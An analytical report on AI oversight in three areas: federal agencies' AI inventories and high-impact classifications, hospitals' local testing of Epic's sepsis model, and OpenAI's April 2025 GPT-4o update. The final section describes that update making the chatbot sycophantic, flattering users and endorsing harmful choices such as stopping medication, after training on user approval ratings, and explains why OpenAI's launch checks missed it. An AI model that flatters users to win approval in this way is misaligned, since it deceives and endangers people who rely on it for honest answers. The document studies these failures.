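Agencies only had to answer for deployed uses, so many of the blanks are legitimate, and we can't infer from the 45 of 445 high-impact systems with reported testing that only 10% have been tested. The VA, for example, lists 215 high-impact uses, but only about 90 were in full operation in April. Brookings counted only deployed high-impact uses and still found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information.

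The 82 uses with testing "in progress" may be more worrying than the blanks. The questions apply to deployed systems, so agencies presumably put most of these 82 into service before they had finished testing them.

### What happened at the deadline

For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the government technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline. The Department of Labor gave the clearest account of stopping AI uses, saying it had "paused or discontinued" any that did not meet the standards, but the article gives no number and names no system. NASA said it had removed uses that fell short, but did not make clear whether it had switched them off or only taken them off the list.

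The VA said it had complied. It filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. Ninety is twice the number of uses with completed testing in the whole consolidated file, so either that file predates the VA's update or many of the VA's answers were "in progress".

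Some agencies appear to have kept systems running without meeting the requirements. When the Environmental Protection Agency updated its inventory after the deadline, its one deployed high-impact use had not met all of them. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed no completed independent review and a monitoring process still in development. Five large departments (Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security) had posted no update. Homeland Security was then using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers photograph people and match their faces against a database.

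FedScoop found almost no waivers. It describes one, in which the Department of Energy waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The tool did not need a waiver, because the department classes it as not high-impact.

Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had retired four AI uses since January. One was the "Hurricane Score", which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since 2019 to rate how likely a noncitizen was to abscond. Another was a résumé screener that ICE had deployed only in January. The article reports no official reason for either decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the department retired the tools because of the rule or because they did not work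 well.

### Missing and wrong entries

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has repeatedly found faults in the inventories. When GAO reviewed 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022, it found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. Two agencies had listed items they later decided were not AI.

The more serious problem is that agencies leave some AI uses off their lists. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) examined the tax agency's internal list of 126 active uses. Officials told the auditors about several AI tools that contractors supplied to help build criminal cases, but none was on the list. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the use would benefit the agency. GAO looked for omissions by reading documents and interviewing staff, so it can show that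 the list was incomplete but not how much was missing.

The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first, published in March 2026, listed seven uses, all at an early stage. Yet the agency had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud in its loan programs, and a senator asked in 2024 why it had not reported this, according to ExecutiveGov. Fraud detection is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, but according to FedScoop, the agency identified no high-impact uses when it compiled its inventory.

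Even a listed system can have the wrong status. Until July, Homeland Security's inventory showed an ICE translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed. The corrected entry gives a start date of June 2025, so ICE had used the tool for about a year without the public answers about safeguards that are required for a deployed high-impact system.

### Agencies classify their own systems

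Agencies have decided that 110 of the uses OMB's list presumes to be high-impact are not high-impact. That is about one for every four uses they accept as high-impact. The ratio proves little by itself, since some of the 110 decisions are surely right. The changes agencies made over time and the differences between offices are more informative.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies kept the stricter label on 175 uses, about 85% of those that had it in 2024, removed it from 32, and added it to eight. The 32 include nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, including software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

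Two agencies within Homeland Security interpret that phrase differently. Brookings found that ICE marked a use as not high-impact whenever the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection kept the high-impact label on uses while noting that the output was not the sole basis for action. The same use could therefore be subject to the stop rule at one agency but not the other.

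Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the test is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's AI policies, said it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision. She would instead ask whether the system is part of the decision process at all. Her test would be easier to apply but would cover many more systems, including some that hardly matter. The phrase "principal basis" predates the Trump administration, since OMB used it in the 2024 memo.

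Some downgrades look reasonable. Shortly after the deadline, the Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In normal use, a general office assistant seems unlikely to be the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights.

Others are harder to defend. FedScoop reports that in July, Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard information it had already published. ICE moved a license-plate reader back to pilot status, although Homeland Security says the tool went into operation in September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard fields, which had all read "in progress". The department upgraded only one tool, a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration.

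Incentives probably explain why waivers are so rare. A waiver requires a risk assessment by a senior official, a report to OMB and a public admission that the agency is skipping a safeguard. A downgrade requires a written note, after which the safeguards no longer apply. An official who wants to keep a non-compliant system would usually find the downgrade easier. Most of the 110 exemptions may still be justified, and the 85% that kept their label suggest that many officials apply the rule in good faith. The best way to find out would be to give outside reviewers a sample of the 110, without the agencies' conclusions, and see how often they agree with the agencies. New York City's hiring law raises the same doubt because it lets employers judge whether it covers their software.

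### The case for letting agencies decide

Whether a use is high-impact depends on what staff do with the output, and the people who run a program usually know that best. An OMB analyst reading a one-paragraph description could not tell whether visa officers follow a ranking or ignore it. OMB asks agencies to have trained officials make these decisions at "the lowest appropriate level", preferably those responsible for the program's results. If OMB had to classify all 3,611 uses itself, it would need a large staff or have to decide with very little information.

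Delay also has drawbacks. In a White House statement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of OMB blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated procurement for the widening gap in agencies' adoption of AI. Findings from Brookings give this some support. The current and former federal technologists it interviewed described a cautious culture, and nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were still in pilot or earlier. Stopping a system can also do harm. If missing paperwork led a VA hospital to switch off a tool that finds growths during colonoscopies, doctors might miss some growths. An inflexible rule would encourage agencies to hide such systems.

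These are good reasons to let the agency make the first decision, but weaker reasons to leave that decision unchecked. Local knowledge is only useful if the agency has people with the time and skill to apply it. GAO found that one research group at the tax agency lost 63 people who had worked on AI. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that agencies with little money may struggle to build the same safeguards as wealthier ones.

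OMB could keep the discretion and still require as much for a downgrade as for a waiver. The 2024 memo nearly did this, because only the Chief AI Officer could exempt a listed use, and the officer had to send OMB the reasons and evidence within 30 days. Restoring that requirement would add some work for about 110 of the 3,611 uses. It would not help with tools that agencies leave out of the inventory, such as the ones the tax agency omitted.

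## US hospitals: who tests the models they buy

Hospitals have the same difficulty as banks that rely on a vendor's language model, because another company built the tool. In 2024, 80% of the US hospitals that used predictive AI got at least some of it from the company that supplies their electronic health records, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a survey brief by ONC, the federal office for health information technology.

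The best-known of these tools warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Sepsis is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose records software runs in about half of US hospitals, sells a model that rescores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, the Food and Drug Administration did not have to review the tool before hospitals used it, and nobody had a formal system for tracking its performance across sites. Any testing was therefore up to each hospital.

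### Why a purchased model needs a local test

A model learns from one set of patients, records and routines, and the hospital that buys it may differ in all three. A university hospital treats more complicated cases than a community hospital. One emergency department gets blood results within an hour and another takes longer, so a model would score the same patient on complete data in one and partial data in the other.

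Routines matter because a model can learn from what staff do. Doctors who suspect sepsis order antibiotics, so an antibiotic order predicts a sepsis diagnosis very well. A model that uses such orders will look accurate in a test, but doctors will often already suspect sepsis when they get its alerts.

Conditions also change after a hospital buys a model. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a handbook chapter for academic medical centres, gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed patients, treatments and record-keeping all at once. Many clinical models became less reliable, but their scores looked as confident as before.

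### What Michigan found in 2021

The University of Michigan's health system had licensed Epic's sepsis model and had a committee overseeing how it used machine learning. The committee's chair, Karandeep Singh, became curious about how little vendors disclosed, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Nobody had independently validated the model, so he and his colleagues did it themselves.

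Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Using diagnostic criteria used by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and by Medicare, they found sepsis in 2,552 hospitalizations (7%). According to a summary by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the model missed 1,709 of these (67%), even though it sent alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations. About 6,900 hospitalizations therefore had an alert, and 843 of them, roughly one in eight, involved sepsis.

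Those results depend on the threshold, unlike the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The Michigan team measured 0.63, while Epic's documentation gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

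Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but objected that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. A hospital bills for sepsis after its doctors have recognized it, so the model had learned to predict their decisions. A later study tested the model using only data recorded before patients received treatment or medical tests, and its accuracy was no better than chance, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). This result is more serious than the AUC of 0.63, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before doctors have acted.

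Epic responded that the study lacked the "validation, analysis, and tuning that organizations need to do before deployment" (quoted in Tech Brew's *Disease-flagging medical algorithm performs substantially worse than reported*, 2021). In other words, Epic considered local testing the hospital's job. By then, hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model without any published independent test to rely on.

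Michigan's result did not establish how well the model worked elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside validations of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, which is below chance, to 0.83, which matches Epic's top figure.

### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. According to the AI Incident Database's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), Epic began work on it in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, so the paper cannot have prompted the project. The new model uses the current international definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients.

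Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. On the same patients, the new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time the vendor's figure was close to the measured results.

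The details still varied a lot between sites:

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because no blood count was ready in the first hour | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

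The best argument for local testing is that hospitals need different alert thresholds. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer. Hospitals don't repeat a drug trial before prescribing the drug, and they may not need to repeat all of a model's validation either, since a good study elsewhere can show that the model ranks patients well. But a hospital still needs local testing to decide where to set the alert and to find out how many alerts its nurses will get, which takes less work than a full validation.

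Wong and colleagues think the new model is better at finding infections that patients bring with them than infections that begin in hospital, which are harder to predict. That would help explain its lower scores at the two university hospitals, which treat more complex patients. The blood count matters because Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if there isn't one. As a result, 30% of sepsis patients at Michigan had no reliable score before they met the criteria for sepsis.

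Even the better model produces many false alarms. Staff would have to handle or silence between 21 and 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. The researchers did not measure whether the model reduced deaths. All four systems had tuned the model, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform in a hospital that installs it untuned.

In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 still used the first. Organizations using the first version cannot count the 2026 results as evidence for their model, though they can treat them as a reason to replace it.

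### What hospitals report

National figures come from a survey that the American Hospital Association sends to every US hospital. ONC found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their records system in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. It then asked those hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated on local data:

| Evaluated for | Any models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 |
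|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Performance after deployment | 79% | Not asked | 58% |

The lower figures that people usually quote come from a *Health Affairs* study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota. It found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 61% of those evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: Hospitals Need to Improve Accuracy, Bias Measurement in AI*. The accuracy and bias figures are close to ONC's 2023 figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models, and far below its figures for hospitals that tested any (80% and 73%). The study therefore probably used the stricter measure, so a hospital outside the 61% may well have tested a few models.

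The share of hospitals that said they test all or most models for bias rose by 13 percentage points from 2023 to 2024, which is encouraging. It is less clear how much testing each hospital does.

### What a "yes" establishes

The respondent, usually the chief information officer, picks "all", "most", "some", "few", "none" or "don't know" for each kind of evaluation. The survey has no questions about test results, dates or sample sizes. A hospital can therefore truthfully count its sepsis model as tested for accuracy even if it last checked the model in 2019, or if it found poor accuracy and changed nothing.

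Counting models also doesn't show whether hospitals tested the important ones. A hospital with ten models could test the eight that predict missed appointments and late payments, skip the two that predict sepsis and falls, and still answer that it had tested "most" of its models.

Hospitals report evaluations that used data "from your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital can count a test done at the university hospital that owns it. In the four-system study, thresholds differed widely between institutions, and a small hospital may differ from its parent just as much.

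The "don't know" answers may be the most informative part of the survey. In 2024, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI said they had evaluated at least a few models for accuracy, 15% did not know whether they had, and only about 3% said they had evaluated none. For bias, 21% did not know and about 5% said they had evaluated none. So the weakness hospitals admit to is mostly poor record-keeping, which an inventory would fix at little cost.

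Three-quarters of hospitals named more than one party as accountable for evaluation, and a quarter named four. ONC compares this with the layers of control in banking, but the 2011 guidance gave each layer a distinct job. A hospital that named four parties may have given each a distinct job too, or each party may expect another to run the test.

Only 51% of hospitals answered the 2024 survey. ONC weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and location, but this weighting can't correct for hospitals that didn't answer because they had little to report.

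### Staff, data and money

The hospitals that test least tend to have the fewest resources. The figures below appear to use the "all or most models" measure, since they match its totals:

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | After deployment, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 62% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 59% | 47% |
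| All others | 63% | 74% | 61% |
| Customers of the leading records vendor | 69% | 80% | 63% |
| Customers of other vendors | 53% | 52% | 49% |

The gap between independent hospitals and system members grew from 22 to 35 percentage points in a year. Size seems to matter less, since 65% of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds tested for accuracy in 2024, compared with 74% of those with 400 or more. System members probably test more because a system can employ one group of analysts for all its hospitals. Some of the gap may also come from members counting tests run by their parent system.

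Hospitals that build their own models or have higher profit margins are more likely to test the models they use, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. A hospital that can build a model already has the people and data to test one. Nong told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy "off the shelf" products that may not suit their patients. These hospitals arguably need local tests the most, because their patients are less likely to resemble those in the training data.

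Even with more money, small hospitals would have too few patients to measure a model's accuracy precisely. A remote hospital that sees 1,200 patients a year would have about 40 sepsis cases at the average rate in the four-system study, 3.3%. If the model catches 24 of them, its measured sensitivity is 60%, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 40), or about 15 percentage points. The true figure could plausibly be between 45% and 75%. To narrow the margin to 5 points, the hospital would need about 370 cases, which would take about nine years to collect.

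Testing for bias is even harder. If 15% of the hospital's sepsis patients are Black, it has six such cases a year, too few for a reliable comparison between groups. Large systems have enough patients to make the comparison. In the four-system study, Wong and colleagues found no sign that the new model worked disproportionately better or worse for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity, after considering how common sepsis was in each group.

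### From intake to withdrawal

The handbook chapter describes a full cycle for a purchased model, and Michigan's experience shows how parts of it work in practice.

When a hospital first reviews a model, it asks the vendor for a model card, a standard summary of the model's intended patients, known limits and results for different patient groups. A vendor that can't supply the group results may not know its own product well. Analysts then run the model on the hospital's past records, as the Michigan team did in its 2021 study.

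If the results are good enough, the model runs in silent mode, where it scores current patients but staff do not see the scores. This shows how many alerts the model would send on a normal day, which past records can only approximate. A named group then decides whether to go live.

After that, several kinds of staff monitor the model. Data scientists check accuracy across patient groups every month and compare predicted with actual risk every quarter. Clinical informatics staff count alerts every week. Department heads track how often doctors override the model, and quality officers check whether patients are doing better. Override rates and alert counts fall under what NIST calls human factors. Problems often show up in them before they show up in the accuracy figures, because nurses stop responding to a model they distrust.

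The handbook's schedule is a lot of work. It adds up to between 89 and 132 checks per tool per year. Hospitals that use AI report about nine kinds of use on average (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). A hospital with one tool for each of nine uses would have about 800 to 1,200 checks a year. Software can do most of the counting, but someone has to read the results and act on them.

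When a measure crosses a preset limit, a governance committee decides whether to retrain the model, change how staff use it or withdraw it. The handbook recommends writing the withdrawal criteria before the model goes live, and Michigan's case suggests why. Its own researchers reported in 2021 that the sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases, but the health system was still using that version for live alerts when it switched to the new one in November 2024.

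There were reasonable grounds for keeping the weak sepsis alarm. Clinical guidelines strongly recommend screening for sepsis, and switching the alarm off with nothing to replace it could have been worse. Wong and colleagues say that running both versions silently would have been the ideal test, but that the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care. Instead, the hospitals tuned the new version on past patients, used it for the alerts and kept the old version running silently for comparison. Michigan would have had another option in 2021 if it had set a withdrawal criterion in advance and had a simpler screening method to fall back on.

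### Sharing the work

Vendors could take on more of the testing, since they already have software in every customer's records system. Epic's local tuning is a step toward this. The danger is that the vendor also chooses what counts as a correct prediction, which was the main point of dispute in 2021. A vendor's testing tool would be much more credible if hospitals or an outside body defined sepsis and the tool only calculated the results.

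Hospitals can also pool their results. In the four-system study, each site ran the same analysis on its own data and shared only the results, so patient records stayed on site. Together, ten remote hospitals like the one above could gather 400 sepsis cases in a year, enough to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. A permanent registry could pool results for every widely used model, and would have warned users of the first sepsis model much earlier. The pooled figure would be an average across different hospitals, so each hospital would still have to set its own threshold and count its own alerts.

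Richwine and colleagues mention two possible sources of help with that local work: the practice network of the Health AI Partnership, which supports organizations that adopt AI, and the federal Rural Health Transformation Program. They present both as promising but offer no evidence yet that either has led to more testing.

Accreditation has more force because hospitals work hard to satisfy accreditors. The Joint Commission, the best-known US accreditor, has certification standards for health AI. Staff training is one of their five pillars, according to a July 2026 opinion article in HIT Consultant. Trained nurses are more likely to notice bad alerts, but training alone doesn't measure how many cases a hospital's model misses. An accreditor could ask for the date, version and result of the last local test of each high-risk model, much as a bank examiner would.

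All these remedies suit predictive models, whose predictions can be checked against what later happens, such as whether a patient turns out to have sepsis. Hospitals are now adding generative AI, whose output, like a bank's contract summaries, can't be checked that way. In 2025, 61% of hospitals used generative AI within their records system, up from 32% a year earlier, and 77% used it in some form. Its most common use is to draft notes from recordings of appointments. After adjusting for other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but not significantly less likely to use generative AI. With the same adjustment, independent hospitals, which test their predictive models least, were 16 points less likely than members of multi-hospital systems to use generative AI.

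The American Hospital Association (2026) now asks hospitals a separate question about how much of their generative AI they have evaluated, and gives "usefulness of generated text" as an example of accuracy. A hospital could meet that description by asking doctors whether they like the AI-generated notes. Someone would have to compare a sample of the notes with the recordings to find out whether they leave out a drug allergy.

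## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

Before OpenAI can test ChatGPT, it has to decide what makes a response good, which is difficult because people use the chatbot for everything from algebra to deeply personal advice. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot flatter users and agree with them far too readily. The company had tested the update in four ways, and some of its testers had noticed that something was wrong. It withdrew the update within days.

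Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and it covers more than compliments. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists replies that users reported, including one that endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the withdrawal, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At that scale, a fault that harmed only one user in 100,000 would have harmed 5,000 people.

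The 2 May account is unusually detailed, but it is a company's description of its own mistake. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) fills some of the gaps. The two reporters and their colleagues at the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously.

### Four checks, and which of them could block a launch

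OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each one, engineers test many small changes separately, combine them into a single model and then evaluate that model for launch. OpenAI lists four kinds of check:

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Did a bad result block the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Not automatically |
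| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model came across to experienced staff who spent a lot of time with it | Not automatically |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Yes, for most |
| Small A/B tests | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Not automatically |

In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and others the old one, and compares how they respond.

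A bad result on a blocking evaluation is enough to stop a launch. If the evaluation is non-blocking, decision-makers can weigh the result against other evidence. OpenAI described only its safety evaluations as blocking, and even within safety it used tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Managers considered holding the update back because of the other checks, but no rule required them to.

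According to OpenAI, the spot checks came before the A/B tests, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that they came afterwards. If the reporters are right, the decision-makers already had encouraging figures from real users when they heard the testers' doubts.

### Why each check missed the flattery

The offline evaluations mostly looked good because none of them tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that research part of the launch process. The lack of a sycophancy evaluation is hard to excuse, because OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already ruled out sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and Georgetown Law points to two public sets of test questions for it.

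Safety evaluations missed the problem because they mostly dealt with malicious users. A sycophantic model endangers ordinary users who want an honest opinion and get praise instead, such as someone who tells ChatGPT they have given up their medication.

The staff spot checks were open-ended but did not explicitly include sycophancy. OpenAI says some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

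The A/B tests were misleading because OpenAI judged them by the same kind of user rating it had used to train the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The model had therefore been trained to win the approval that the A/B test measured. A larger test would have measured that approval more precisely but been just as misleading. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people who had the winning version, which staff called HH, were also more likely to come back every day, but one would expect that whether the model was a good assistant or a flattering one.

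Testing changes one at a time also hid the problem. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal scores a frank answer 10 points above a flattering one, and each of four changes shifts the comparison 3 points towards the flattering one. With any one change, the frank answer still wins by 7 points. With all four, the flattering answer wins by 2. Only a test of the combined model can catch this, and although OpenAI did test the combined model, it did not test it for sycophancy.

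### What the testers noticed

Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back an update that scored well and that users liked. It released the update, and a week later said this had been "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise users in exaggerated terms. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag the problem. Both can be true if the discussion stayed on Slack and the launch reviewers were told only that the model felt off. In that case, the decision-makers got a much vaguer warning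 than the team could have given them.

Neither account names the person who approved the launch. Georgetown Law lists this among its open questions, along with the score the update needed to pass.

### From rollout to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended |
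| Late Sunday night | Changed the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its longer account |

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. OpenAI changed it in one night and says this removed much of the harm. But a new prompt affects a model's answers less than further training does, so the company also restored an earlier version of the model. This took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

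OpenAI responded quickly. By comparison, the University of Michigan's health system kept using its sepsis alarm for three more years after its own researchers had shown that it performed poorly. Responding quickly is easier for a software company, because it can usually go back to the previous version.

Rolling back helps only if the previous version is sound. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Its launch process had no sycophancy test, so the company had no established way to measure how much less sycophantic GG was than HH. A stop rule for a chatbot should therefore name the version to restore,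 and there should be current evidence that this version is sound.

The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases suggest that the rollback dealt with only the most obvious part of the problem, because an update that lasted less than a week cannot account for problems that continued through the spring and summer. They do not establish that the chatbot caused the crises.

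### A risk missing from the test list

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, and in August it published results in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its report on how it tested the model that replaced GPT-4o. On a fixed set of messages that might elicit flattery, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

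These are large improvements, but OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. A model tends to do well on a score it has trained on, as happened with the thumbs-up ratings in April. The A/B figures are more convincing because they come from real conversations. They would be more convincing still if people outside the company had graded a sample of the answers.

Sycophancy then becomes hard to track in OpenAI's public reports. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers ChatGPT's default model of May 2026, gives no score for it. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August, has no section on it. OpenAI may well still run the test privately. It does publish results for emotional reliance, which overlaps with sycophancy, but a model could pass that test and still praise a bad business plan.

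GPT-5 itself went out with two related risks untested. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from October, introduced tests for unhealthy emotional reliance and for conversations with people who show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. Neither test had existed when the August version launched. Run afterwards on that version, they gave these results:

| Share of answers within OpenAI's policies | August version | October version |
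|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low August scores do not mean that ChatGPT failed half of such users in practice. The choice of cases also makes the improvement look larger than it would on ordinary conversations. Even so, less than four months after the April update, OpenAI had again launched a model without measuring a known risk. It knew about the risk of emotional dependency, since the August card describes its work on the problem as unfinished. Deciding whether a known but unmeasured risk should delay a launch is much harder than adding a test for the last failure.

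### Monitoring that worked only after full release

OpenAI expanded the April rollout from its first users to everyone in about a day, and took another two days to see that the model was misbehaving. If it had paused at 5% of users for three days, about 25 million weekly users would have had the update instead of 500 million, and their complaints would probably have been enough for OpenAI to notice the problem. The A/B test had already given real users the update, but OpenAI could not tell from a thumbs-up what the user liked.

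In its May account, OpenAI promised better A/B tests and, in some cases, an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model and give feedback before launch, but it did not promise slower rollouts.

Later system cards suggest that OpenAI has improved its evaluations. Its early A/B tests of GPT-5 measured sycophancy as well as whether people liked the model. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI collected comments from nearly 200 early-access partners before release. It also took recent user conversations, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and used software to label the results. It estimated, for example, that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's answers might break OpenAI's harassment policy before other safeguards took effect.

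With a label for flattery, the same method could have caught the April problem without exposing any users to it. However, OpenAI warns that the estimates are sometimes significantly biased. The method also replaces only the last answer, so it reveals little about what happens when a model encourages someone over a hundred messages.

Small live tests have a different weakness. They can miss serious harm because it is rare. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. If a new version raised the number of them who got a dangerous answer from one to two, nobody could tell the increase from chance.

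### A warning without authority

The testers were in much the same position as JPMorgan's model reviewers in 2012, who found a real fault but did not stop the approval. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's account, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the company's "biggest miss" was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

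As a remedy, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to block a launch over qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It did not say who would make that decision or how strong the signals would have to be.

It is difficult to check whether OpenAI has kept this promise, because system cards cover released models, and an update that testers had stopped would not normally get one. The clearest new example of a check that can block a model is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI introduced this evaluation when it tightened security around Astra's hacking abilities, in the same summer as its first training pause. The card's alignment tests mostly check whether a model deceives people or gets around restrictions, so a model could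 pass them and still flatter users.

The update of August 2026 is the closest parallel to the April 2025 update. One of its two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, did worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of messages that broke policy tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in bad answers on self-harm during its online tests.

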